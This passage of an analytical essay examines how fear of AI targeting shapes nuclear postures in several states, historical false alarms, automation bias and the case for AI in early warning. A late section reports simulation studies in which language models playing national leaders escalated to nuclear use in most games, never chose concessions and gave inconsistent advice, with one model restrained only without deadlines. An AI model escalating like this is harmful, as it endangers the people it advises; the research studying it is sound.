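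A state that thinks AI has weakened its second strike may add more automation to its nuclear forces, spread its weapons across more kinds of launcher, or plan to launch on warning, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

### China's silos and warning satellites

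China's nuclear arsenal is growing faster than any other. The US Defense Department's December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military put China's operational warheads in the low 600s through 2024, up from the low 200s around 2020, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700 warheads and Russia about 4,300 (Breaking Defense, 2025). An attacker would still have far fewer weapons to find and destroy in China than in Russia.

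For decades, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later. The Pentagon now thinks China is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning. *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025) quotes the evidence. China launched two more infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars would probably then confirm the attack. In December 2024, Chinese crews fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. China has also probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before launch.

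By rough arithmetic, the satellites give China's leaders more time to decide whether to launch. A radar that first detects a warhead 4,000 kilometres away gives about ten minutes' notice. If a Chinese missile needs seven minutes after the order to climb clear of the attack, which was RAND's 1975 estimate for American missiles, the leaders would have three minutes to decide. A satellite alert four minutes into a 30-minute flight would give them 19. Against a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 15 minutes, they would have only four minutes even with the satellite alert.

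Silos are an odd choice for a government that mainly fears AI will find its weapons, because an attacker already knows where silos are. By Lieber and Press's figures, accurate warheads could destroy nearly all of them. Building them makes sense if China intends to launch before the warheads arrive, or wants an attacker to use up warheads on them, but neither reason depends on the use of AI in targeting.

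The Pentagon's explanation is mostly political. It says Chinese officers see their forces as weaker than America's and want enough nuclear strength to deter or restrain the United States in a war over Taiwan. Beijing called the findings exaggerated and said they served to smear China and justify higher American military budgets, according to Anews' *Pentagon warns of rising Chinese threat to homeland* (2025). The Pentagon has an interest in portraying the Chinese threat as large, but independent researchers found the silo fields in commercial satellite images in 2021. The claims about loaded silos and alert times, however, rest on American intelligence.

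Chinese specialists write about both American surveillance and AI, though the examples known abroad tend to treat them separately. The naval study of American sensors in the Miyako Strait, which Stefanick cites, is about sonar ranges. Lu Chuanying, who used to head a cyberspace research centre at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, wrote in January 2025 about AI inside facilities such as nuclear control systems. According to Su and colleagues, he worries that people cannot see how such a system reaches its conclusions, which complicates decisions and makes them doubt the system in an emergency. This concern about a state's own software is a reason against automating.

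Su and colleagues also describe a fear of false negatives, in which a warning system misses a fast, precise and stealthy attack. One of them, Lora Saalman, has written about this fear in connection with China's nuclear posture. The fear gives a state a reason to add AI to its warning system, because software may catch a faint track that people overlook. By Schelling's trade-off, the state then has to accept more false alarms, and each one is more dangerous once the state plans to launch on warning.

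China's submarine force looks more like a response to fear of AI surveillance than its silos do. The Pentagon once expected the submarines to have to sail past many American sensors, to waters north and east of Hawaii, before their missiles could reach the American east coast. Their newer missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 kilometres and can hit much of the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon thinks China would probably keep the submarines in the South China Sea and the Bohai Gulf, where its own ships and aircraft can protect them. But any navy would want a longer-range missile, so the JL-3 does not prove that China fears AI in particular.

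Only China's leader, Xi Jinping, can order a nuclear launch, and in November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. If Horowitz is right that autocrats may prefer algorithms to officers they distrust, Xi has plenty of reason to consider them. Erickson counts at least eight generals whom Xi's anti-corruption campaign removed from the rocket force between July 2023 and August 2024. The Pentagon has suggested a link between the removals and fraud in silo construction. So far, Xi has replaced officers with other officers rather than algorithms. In July 2023, he gave the force's two top posts to a navy officer and an air force officer, and the navy officer has since been removed too.

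### Russia and the American missile shield

Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence, would combine warning satellites, high-energy weapons and interceptors. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives an expected cost of $185 billion, with a first capability in 2028 and the full system in 2035.

The interceptors worry Russia because they could shoot down the missiles that survived an American first strike. The plan also includes "left of launch" measures, which use cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher to stop a missile before it takes off. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told the Washington Examiner that these attacks would be a core component. When an American review in 2019 listed attacks on launchers as part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and shelters, Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected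 that it presented a first-strike capability as defence.

Russia and China made a similar complaint in a joint statement. They accused the United States of denying that offensive and defensive weapons are linked, and said Golden Dome encourages weapons that destroy missiles before launch. The passage quoted in the New Republic does not mention AI, but AI would help with both missile defence and strikes before launch. One Golden Dome contractor advertises AI for tracking threats, and the classified research that Reuters described in 2018 was meant to find launchers before they fire. Russian planners may therefore fear AI too, but their stated complaint is about missile defence and pre-emptive attack.

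Russia objects more to future American missile defences than to today's. Rethink Priorities estimates that the Russian warheads that survived a first strike would outnumber today's American interceptors by at least ten to one. But new missiles and submarines take many years to develop, so Russia has to start preparing for the defences of 2035 before it knows how well those defences will work.

Russia's most unusual answer is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone built to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal target. Interceptors in space or on land cannot stop it because it travels underwater. Vladimir Putin unveiled it in March 2018 with several other new weapons, which he presented as a reply to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences.

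Poseidon has no crew, but a person can still order its launch, so it need not be a system of automated retaliation. After launch it has to navigate by itself, because radio barely penetrates seawater, and it is unclear whether anyone could call it back. It would take far longer than a missile to arrive, so it suits delayed retaliation but does not give a leader under attack more time to decide.

General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the Soviet-era Perimeter system was still on duty. McGuire spoke of it in the present tense in 2026. Neither statement establishes whether a crew still takes the last step or whether newer software has replaced any part of the system. Perimeter is too old to be a response to modern AI, though fear of AI could be a reason to keep it.

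Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine permits nuclear use on reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack. It also permits nuclear use after an attack, even a conventional one, on sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Fear of precise non-nuclear missiles is enough to explain the second condition, although AI that found such sites faster would make it more likely to matter.

### North Korea's advance orders

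North Korea has come closest to declaring a dead hand. A law its parliament adopted in September 2022 requires that, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately," following an operation plan decided in advance (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

The North Korean clause has a broader trigger than Perimeter, which required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff. The clause requires neither, so a conventional missile aimed at a command bunker might satisfy it, as might a cyberattack that cut Kim Jong Un's links to his forces. Whoever carries out the plan would have to judge, from whatever information still reached them, whether the command system was in danger.

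An operation plan decided in advance could be a set of sealed orders, and the quoted clause does not refer to sensors or software, so "automatically" does not have to mean by machine. Analysts at the time read the clause partly as delegation. A Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, cites their warning that giving lower commanders launch authority could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

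Kim cited Kill Chain, a South Korean plan to hit North Korean missiles before they can fire, as a sign that the situation was getting worse. A companion plan targets North Korea's leaders, and American and South Korean forces have practised decapitation strikes together. The 2022 law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. Each side is therefore prepared to strike first if it thinks the other is about to, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar.

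Article 89 of North Korea's new constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority" to the state nuclear command organization, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). This is milder than what newspapers reported in May 2026, which was that the constitution required an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim. Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response* linked the change to the American and Israeli attacks that had killed Iran's leaders that spring, but the wording it quotes comes from the nuclear policy law and nearly matches the 2022 text.

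The Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, which covers a briefing by South Korea's intelligence service, does not mention an automatic strike either. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that North Korea did not put the constitution online itself until November 2026. The press seems to have mistaken an old law for a new one.

Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changed. The Institute for the Study of War says the article is North Korea's first mention of delegation in its nuclear command, and sees a possible move towards decentralized control. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only disclosed plans for wartime delegation that had existed for years. The 38 North account is more convincing, because an advance plan for a strike without Kim already implied that somebody else could launch.

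38 North also thinks the document combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so the attack on Iran may not explain Article 89. The attack cannot explain the automatic clause, which is more than three years older. It may have made Pyongyang more eager to publicize both.

North Korea is also spreading its nuclear weapons across more mobile launchers, which makes delegation more useful, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A crew in a remote valley may survive an attack but lose touch with the capital. Delegation would let that crew retaliate anyway, but it also raises the risk of a mistaken launch. If ten such crews each had an independent 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The law lets Kim delegate, but outsiders don't know whether he would, since he would have to give up some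 of the absolute control on which his rule depends.

AI is at most an unspoken part of this fear. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, told the press that the leadership's biggest fear after the Iran war would be satellite tracking. According to Iranian media, Israel had followed Iranian leaders through hacked traffic cameras. That would be harder in Pyongyang, which has few such cameras. Software that searches images or follows vehicles would make either method more dangerous. In his speeches, Kim treats AI as something to acquire. At a party congress in early 2026, he ordered work on AI and space technology for defence.

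### Iran's retaliation without its leaders

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in 2026 it suffered the kind of attack North Korea fears. An American and Israeli offensive killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the military leadership. Iranian forces still struck back, including at Gulf Arab states.

On 1 March, Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions "given to them in advance" (NDTV and the Arab Times, *Iran's military units are acting independently*, 2026). He also praised what he called "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" in a post (quoted in Business Today, 2026). He said Iran had studied two decades of American wars and that bombing its capital did not affect its ability to fight.

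This is good evidence that Iran had issued such instructions, but weaker evidence of how much of the retaliation depended on them. Araghchi had an obvious motive to blame units that nobody controlled, because he was explaining an attack on Oman, which had been an intermediary in recent nuclear talks. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he said. In the same answer, he said the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so it was at least trying to direct them.

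The Jerusalem Post described a directive that let units engage the enemy without orders from central command if necessary. But the directive concerned possible "hostile field elements" in different regions, and may have dealt with enemies on the ground rather than missile strikes abroad.

Iran kept retaliating without an automated system to order it, which supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view that decapitation is an unreliable way to disarm a country. If Foreign Minister Araghchi was telling the truth, the strike on Oman also shows the risk of giving instructions in advance, because local units hit a country that their own government wanted to spare. He could explain the mistake afterwards because the weapons were conventional, but an apology would have meant little after a nuclear strike.

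Araghchi's account suggests that Iran adopted this approach because of American air power in general. The attackers used AI to help sort targets, but Iran's army had watched two decades of American bombing and already had reason to expect to lose its headquarters.

### Pakistan and India

Pakistan's main fear is that India could destroy its nuclear weapons or command system with conventional missiles. During their war in May 2025, Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organization that looks after Pakistan's arsenal. The Arms Control Association says India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure with autonomous weapons that used AI for targeting. It gives no details, and an Indian air force officer publicly denied that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, so the claim needs better evidence.

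Pakistan announced a new conventional rocket force after the war. Horowitz thought Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than secure states would be, but the new force gives it a way to retaliate without nuclear weapons. India, which has a no-first-use policy, has been adding missile submarines, the traditional way to protect the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. In both countries, a body under the prime minister holds formal authority over nuclear use.

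AI surveillance may also have calmed the two countries on one occasion. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, an American company that sells AI forecasts to the military, says it helped ease a flare-up by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use, though it could have looked like it. About 7,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions its software made in 2023 were wrong, and a government that relied on it would have received those too.

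### American officials and AI in nuclear command

The United States is modernizing its nuclear command system as part of a programme that will cost nearly $1 trillion over a decade. American officials have been open about wanting AI in that system and about the limits they say it must have. General Cotton, who later promised the Senate a human in the loop, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

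Integrating AI into nuclear operations is a lower priority for the Pentagon than the public debate suggests. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, wrote in War on the Rocks that it is "clearly taking a back seat." The Pentagon is still working on some parts, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But it is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

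Other accounts are more urgent. The Arms Control Association describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. The New Republic found job advertisements for AI specialists at Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear force. General Dynamics wanted an engineer to simplify command and control, and Lockheed Martin wanted one to bring AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. The advertisements show that contractors are working in this area, but a few vacancies are consistent with a low-priority programme. Strategic Command also has non-nuclear duties, and one of the jobs involved planning for Tomahawk missiles, which today carry conventional warheads.

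In February 2026, more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research met in Washington to discuss the subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which describes the meeting, assumes that AI is already in parts of NC3. The participants listed eight possible uses, including weapons research, maintenance, early warning, planning and advice for the president. They thought research might be among the safer uses and that decision support could carry extreme risks. One panelist argued that slow human communication helps to calm a crisis. That view is hard to reconcile with a January 2026 Pentagon AI strategy that treats AI adoption as a race.

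American discussions of the fear of being targeted are mainly about other states feeling it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, shared Horowitz's worry about states whose nuclear forces are continuously tracked by AI. He thought the danger would be even greater if a state paired such tracking with automated decision-making or launch. American interest in AI for NC3 seems to come more from a wish for faster and clearer information than from a need to respond to a rival's AI.

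### Which fears explain the changes

| State | Attack it fears | Response | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | American strikes on a smaller force, including stealthy ones that sensors miss | More warheads and silos, warning satellites, a move towards launch on warning | Xi decides, possibly within minutes |
| **Russia** | A first strike backed by missile defence, or an attack on its command system | Perimeter still in service, Poseidon, a doctrine that covers attacks on command | Leaders decide; Perimeter's present design is secret |
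| **North Korea** | The killing of Kim and precision strikes on launchers | An "automatic" strike under an advance plan, delegation, mobile launchers | Probably officers with advance orders |
| **Pakistan** | Indian conventional strikes on weapons or command | A conventional rocket force | Civilian and military leaders decide |
| **India** | A nuclear first strike | Missile submarines | The prime minister's council decides |
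| **United States** | Missile attack, and disruption of its command system | New command systems with limited AI, Golden Dome | The president decides |
| **Iran (conventional)** | Bombing of its leaders and headquarters | Advance instructions to dispersed units | Local commanders |

Fear of AI targeting cannot explain Perimeter or the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty, because both came long before anyone had that fear. Putin describes Poseidon as a response to missile defence. It is less clear whether fear of AI targeting influenced North Korea's 2022 law. Kim blamed South Korean precision weapons, but four years earlier Reuters had revealed American research on using AI to find North Korean launchers, and North Korean officials could have read the report.

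Another test is whether a state would still want the new weapon or procedure if its rivals had no AI. China would still want early warning for its silos. North Korea would still need a plan for Kim's death, because spies could find him without AI. The need for longer-range submarine missiles and more mobile launchers depends more on how good a rival's surveillance is, so AI is probably a larger part of the reason for them. Nobody can say how large, because governments rarely separate AI from the satellites and missiles it works with.

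Domestic politics makes the evidence even harder to interpret. The constitution that lets Kim delegate nuclear authority also removed parliament's power to dismiss him, and Xi's wish for great-power status would favour a bigger arsenal even if the existing one were perfectly safe. A state that feared AI above all would probably spend its money on decoys, jamming and less predictable launcher movements. These are cheap and hard to see from outside, and a government that wanted them to work would not announce them.

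## False alarms and machine error in automated retaliation

A state that adopts launch on warning, as the Pentagon thinks China is doing, has to rely on sensors that sometimes give false alarms. So far, people have dismissed every false alarm before anyone fired a nuclear missile. Automating the launch removes the people who can compare a warning with things no sensor measures, such as where the enemy's leader is that week or how many missiles a serious attacker would fire.

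### Alarms that people caught

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack, with 99.9% certainty according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had picked up echoes of its own signal from the moon, which was rising over Norway. The alarm put NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, on its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officers had good reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York.

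American officers held five emergency conferences about possible attacks between October 1979 and June 1980, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The first was on 3 October, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. This seems to be the alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. William Odom, then a military aide at the White House, received a call reporting a launch off Oregon and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

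On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told first that 250 missiles were coming and then that 2,200 were. By one account, he was a minute away from calling the president when his military assistant, William Odom, told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

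Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at other command posts had noticed details that did not fit a real mass attack. The warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The officers established in less than six minutes that the attack was false. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings.

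The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a false alarm at NORAD on a technician who mistakenly loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion. Test software was simulating an attack, and its output reached the live display in a way NORAD could not later reproduce.

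Real missiles caused the next alarm. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one seemed from its early path to be heading for the United States.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip made a NORAD computer put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Displays at command posts showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. But the numbers changed at random, and satellites and radars detected no missiles. Engineers changed the software to catch the error if it recurred. It did on 6 June, and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) says the new software did not immediately identify it.

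In September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system reported five American missiles. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

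### What an automatic rule would have done

The answer depends on where the rule gets its information. The table compares a rule that launches when the central warning display shows an attack with one that checks the satellites and radars directly and launches only if both report an attack.

| Alarm | Rule that reads the central display | Rule that needs satellites and radars to agree |
|---|---|---|
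| **Greenland radar, 1960** | Probably launches | Could not exist, because there were no warning satellites |
| **NORAD test data, November 1979** | Launches | Holds fire |
| **Soviet training launch, March 1980** | Unknown | Unknown, because both could detect the missiles |
| **NORAD chip, June 1980** | Unknown, because the numbers kept changing | Holds fire |
| **Soviet satellites, 1983** | Launches, unless it ignores small attacks | Holds fire |

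Perimeter's rule of waiting for nuclear explosions would have prevented a launch in every one of these false alarms, so the danger comes mainly from systems meant to launch silo missiles before an attack destroys them.

The clearest case is from November 1979, when NORAD's computers showed a complete and plausible attack and automatically sent the false data to command centres in three countries. An automated system that required all the command centres to agree would still have launched, because they all had the same data. People caught the error by asking the satellite and radar operators what their own equipment showed.

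Engineers could program that check, and they could also have programmed Petrov's reasoning by telling the system to ignore attacks of five missiles or fewer. That rule would have prevented retaliation in Petrov's case. But a state that fears decapitation wants the system to respond when a few missiles kill its leaders, and the same rule would make the system ignore that attack.

The training launch of March 1980 would have been even harder to program for. Extra sensors would not have helped, because the missiles were real and every working sensor might have confirmed them. The threat depended on why the Soviet Union had launched them. An officer could consider whether there was a crisis, whether a training season was under way, and why anyone would attack with only four missiles. GAO concluded that such errors could happen again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

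Human judgment has worked in a handful of known false alarms, but most came in fairly calm periods, so they offer limited reassurance about how people would act in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, argued that officers might have gone further if the alarms had come during a political crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. In 1985 testimony, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

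### How likely it is that an alarm is real

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, a good sensor might detect almost every attack and give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. In a million days there would be about ten attacks and 100 false alarms, so only ten of the 110 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

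If a second sensor's errors are independent of the first's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if a shared fault, such as an error in a computer that handles data from both, causes them to give a false alarm together once in 100,000 days, joint false alarms would happen about 1,000 times as often.

| Warning system | Real attacks in a million days | False alarms in a million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
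|---|---|---|---|
| **One sensor** | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| **Two independent sensors** | 10 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| **Two sensors with a shared fault** | 10 | About 10 | 50% |

The fault shared by both sensors is ten times rarer than a false alarm from either one, yet it causes nearly all the remaining false alarms. Adding sensors does not help if all their data pass through the same computer. NORAD had this weakness in 1980, when a single communications system, which GAO called the most critical part of the warning computers, handled the messages to all the command posts. Lowther and McGiffin propose having several algorithms check each warning, but if the data are false, all of them may detect an attack that is not happening.

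If a machine launched whenever both sensors agreed, the shared fault would cause a false launch about once in 274 years, or a yearly risk of 0.36%. The insecure state in the earlier example would accept that risk because it tolerated up to 0.8%, but the secure state would not because its limit was 0.01%.

The actual alarms of 1979 and 1980 came far more often than once in 27 years, with five conferences in 247 days, or about one every seven weeks. If the daily chance of attack was 1 in 100,000, the chance that any one of those conferences concerned a real attack was about 1 in 2,000. Officers who started each conference expecting a mistake were reasoning well, although that habit could make them slow to recognize a real attack.

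If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, an alarm from the single sensor is about 99% likely to be real. A leader who switches on an automated system in a crisis is in effect setting it to treat alarms as that reliable. If the leader has misjudged the crisis and the true chance is still 1 in 100,000, the system will treat an alarm as almost certainly real when it is 91% likely to be false. The Soviet RYaN programme shows how a government might make that mistake, because its computer model counted economic weakness as danger.

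A machine's reported certainty has the same limitation, because it can only reflect the possibilities its designers considered. The designers of the system at Thule had not considered the moon, so its 99.9% certainty could not have accounted for it.

### Testing software for an attack that has never happened

Machine-learning software learns from examples, and nobody has examples of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train it on simulated ones, as Horowitz points out. Real missile tests can provide examples of what a rocket plume looks like, but not of what hundreds of launches look like when the attacker is also jamming radars and blinding satellites. If the simulation is wrong about this, the software will learn the mistake, and a test that uses the same simulation will not reveal the mistake.

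False alarms are easier to study because sensors produce data every day and nearly every day is free of attacks, but rare errors still take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that a system gives a false alarm less than once in n days, its owner has to watch it for about 3n days without one. That means 30,000 days, or 82 years, for the sensor in the example, and more than 800 years for the shared fault. Engineers can replay old data much faster, but the data contain only faults that have already occurred.

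The conditions also change during the test. Rivals build new missiles, satellites age and are replaced, and every software update makes the system slightly different from the one that passed. The June 1980 repair failed even though engineers had seen the fault three days earlier. The largest change would come in a crisis, when the software would have to make its most important decision while both sides moved their forces in ways missing from its peacetime training data.

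Opponents also have reasons to make the software fail. An attacker would want it to mistake real missiles for harmless objects. A third country or a terrorist group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight might try to fake an attack. A rival might cause repeated false alarms so that the owner stopped trusting the system and switched it off. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) describes a workshop where specialists warned that opponents could corrupt training data. Automated retaliation meets all three conditions under which they thought AI was riskiest: high stakes, scarce real data and results that people cannot easily check.

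### Whether a human at the last step would help

If testing cannot make the software trustworthy, a state could keep an officer at the last step before launch to catch the software's mistakes. This works only if the officer is willing to overrule the software, and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes that less likely.

Horowitz cites a 1990s experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which some participants monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and others worked without one. The people with the aid did worse, because they missed events that it did not flag and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Crews of American Patriot air defence missiles made a similar mistake in the 2003 Iraq war, when they trusted the system's identification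 of aircraft too much, which led to fatal attacks on friendly forces.

In a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national security setting. They found that people who knew only a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it and more prone to automation bias. Greater knowledge and experience reduced the problem, so Horowitz recommends training for everyone from warning officers to the senior officials they advise.

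These experiments are only indirect evidence about nuclear warning, because the participants were not trained officers and no lives depended on their answers. Officers who expect false alarms may be more sceptical, as the Americans were in 1979. But an officer whose system has been right for years has little practice at overruling it, and the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that skills decline when people rely on machines. Better software could therefore weaken the human check. Operators would stay suspicious of a system that gave a false alarm every seven weeks, but if it gave one only every 27 years, most of them might have no experience of an error before a dangerous one occurred.

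Newer evidence comes mostly from conventional war. In February 2026, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. People may also spend less time checking targets when AI speeds up the process of choosing them.

### The case for AI in early warning

AI could also prevent some of these errors. A warning system has to separate missiles from everything else that is hot, fast or reflective, and software is good at sorting large amounts of such data. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi writes that software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known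 missiles, or flag sensor readings that suggest a malfunction.

Such software might have caught several of the historical false alarms. A program that compared NORAD's display with the raw satellite and radar data could have flagged the contradiction in November 1979 within seconds instead of a minute. A program monitoring message traffic for anomalies might have detected the failing chip in 1980. Simpler remedies would also have worked. After the June alarms, NORAD added a display that showed its own staff what it was sending to other command posts, and stopped using blank attack warnings to test its communication lines. After the November alarm, it spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software.

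Better software could also give leaders more time to decide, by recognizing a real launch or ruling out a false one sooner. Horowitz argues that this could ease the pressure for a hasty decision. Tired and poorly trained people make mistakes too, and Horowitz also argues that militaries might do harm by trusting good software too little.

AI might save only a little time. A president would have about seven minutes to confirm and answer a submarine-launched attack, and would still be rushed if a program saved two of those minutes. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop said that faster analysis might also encourage leaders to decide faster, using up the time saved. They noted that a government can also gain time without AI, for example by changing its doctrine.

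In the base-rate example, if AI software cut the single sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 100,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9% to 50%. That would greatly help a person who can look for more evidence, but a machine that launched at every alarm would still be wrong half the time. The case for AI in early warning is therefore strong as long as the software only advises, but it gives little support to letting software launch.

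### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make nuclear decisions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one and told only that player about the change.

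At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
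| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. But a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure might not be restrained during a missile attack, when there is always a deadline.

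*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with many more repetitions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked eight models each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

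The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly always chose to threaten nuclear use rather than carry it out. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

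The answers were also inconsistent, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked such a model for advice twice might get two different recommendations.

The two studies report different rates of nuclear use by models partly because they count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 47% of games. The rest of the gap may come from the format, since each side in Payne's games was trying to win and had to react to its opponent's escalation, while models in the benchmark picked a single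 recommendation from a short list. Nobody has given the same scenarios to human experts, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

Neither study measures how a dead hand would behave. A language model in a game interprets a story, generates reasoning about its reputation and picks from many actions. A narrow launch system would compare sensor readings with stored conditions and could take only one action. Its failures would come from false data or from a case its designers had left out, like the training launch of March 1980, rather than from pride or a wish to win. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

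The studies are more relevant to software that advises leaders or summarizes intelligence for them. If such a program readily suggests nuclear threats and gives different advice from one run to the next, an officer with automation bias could pass its errors on to the president.

### How two automated systems could set each other off

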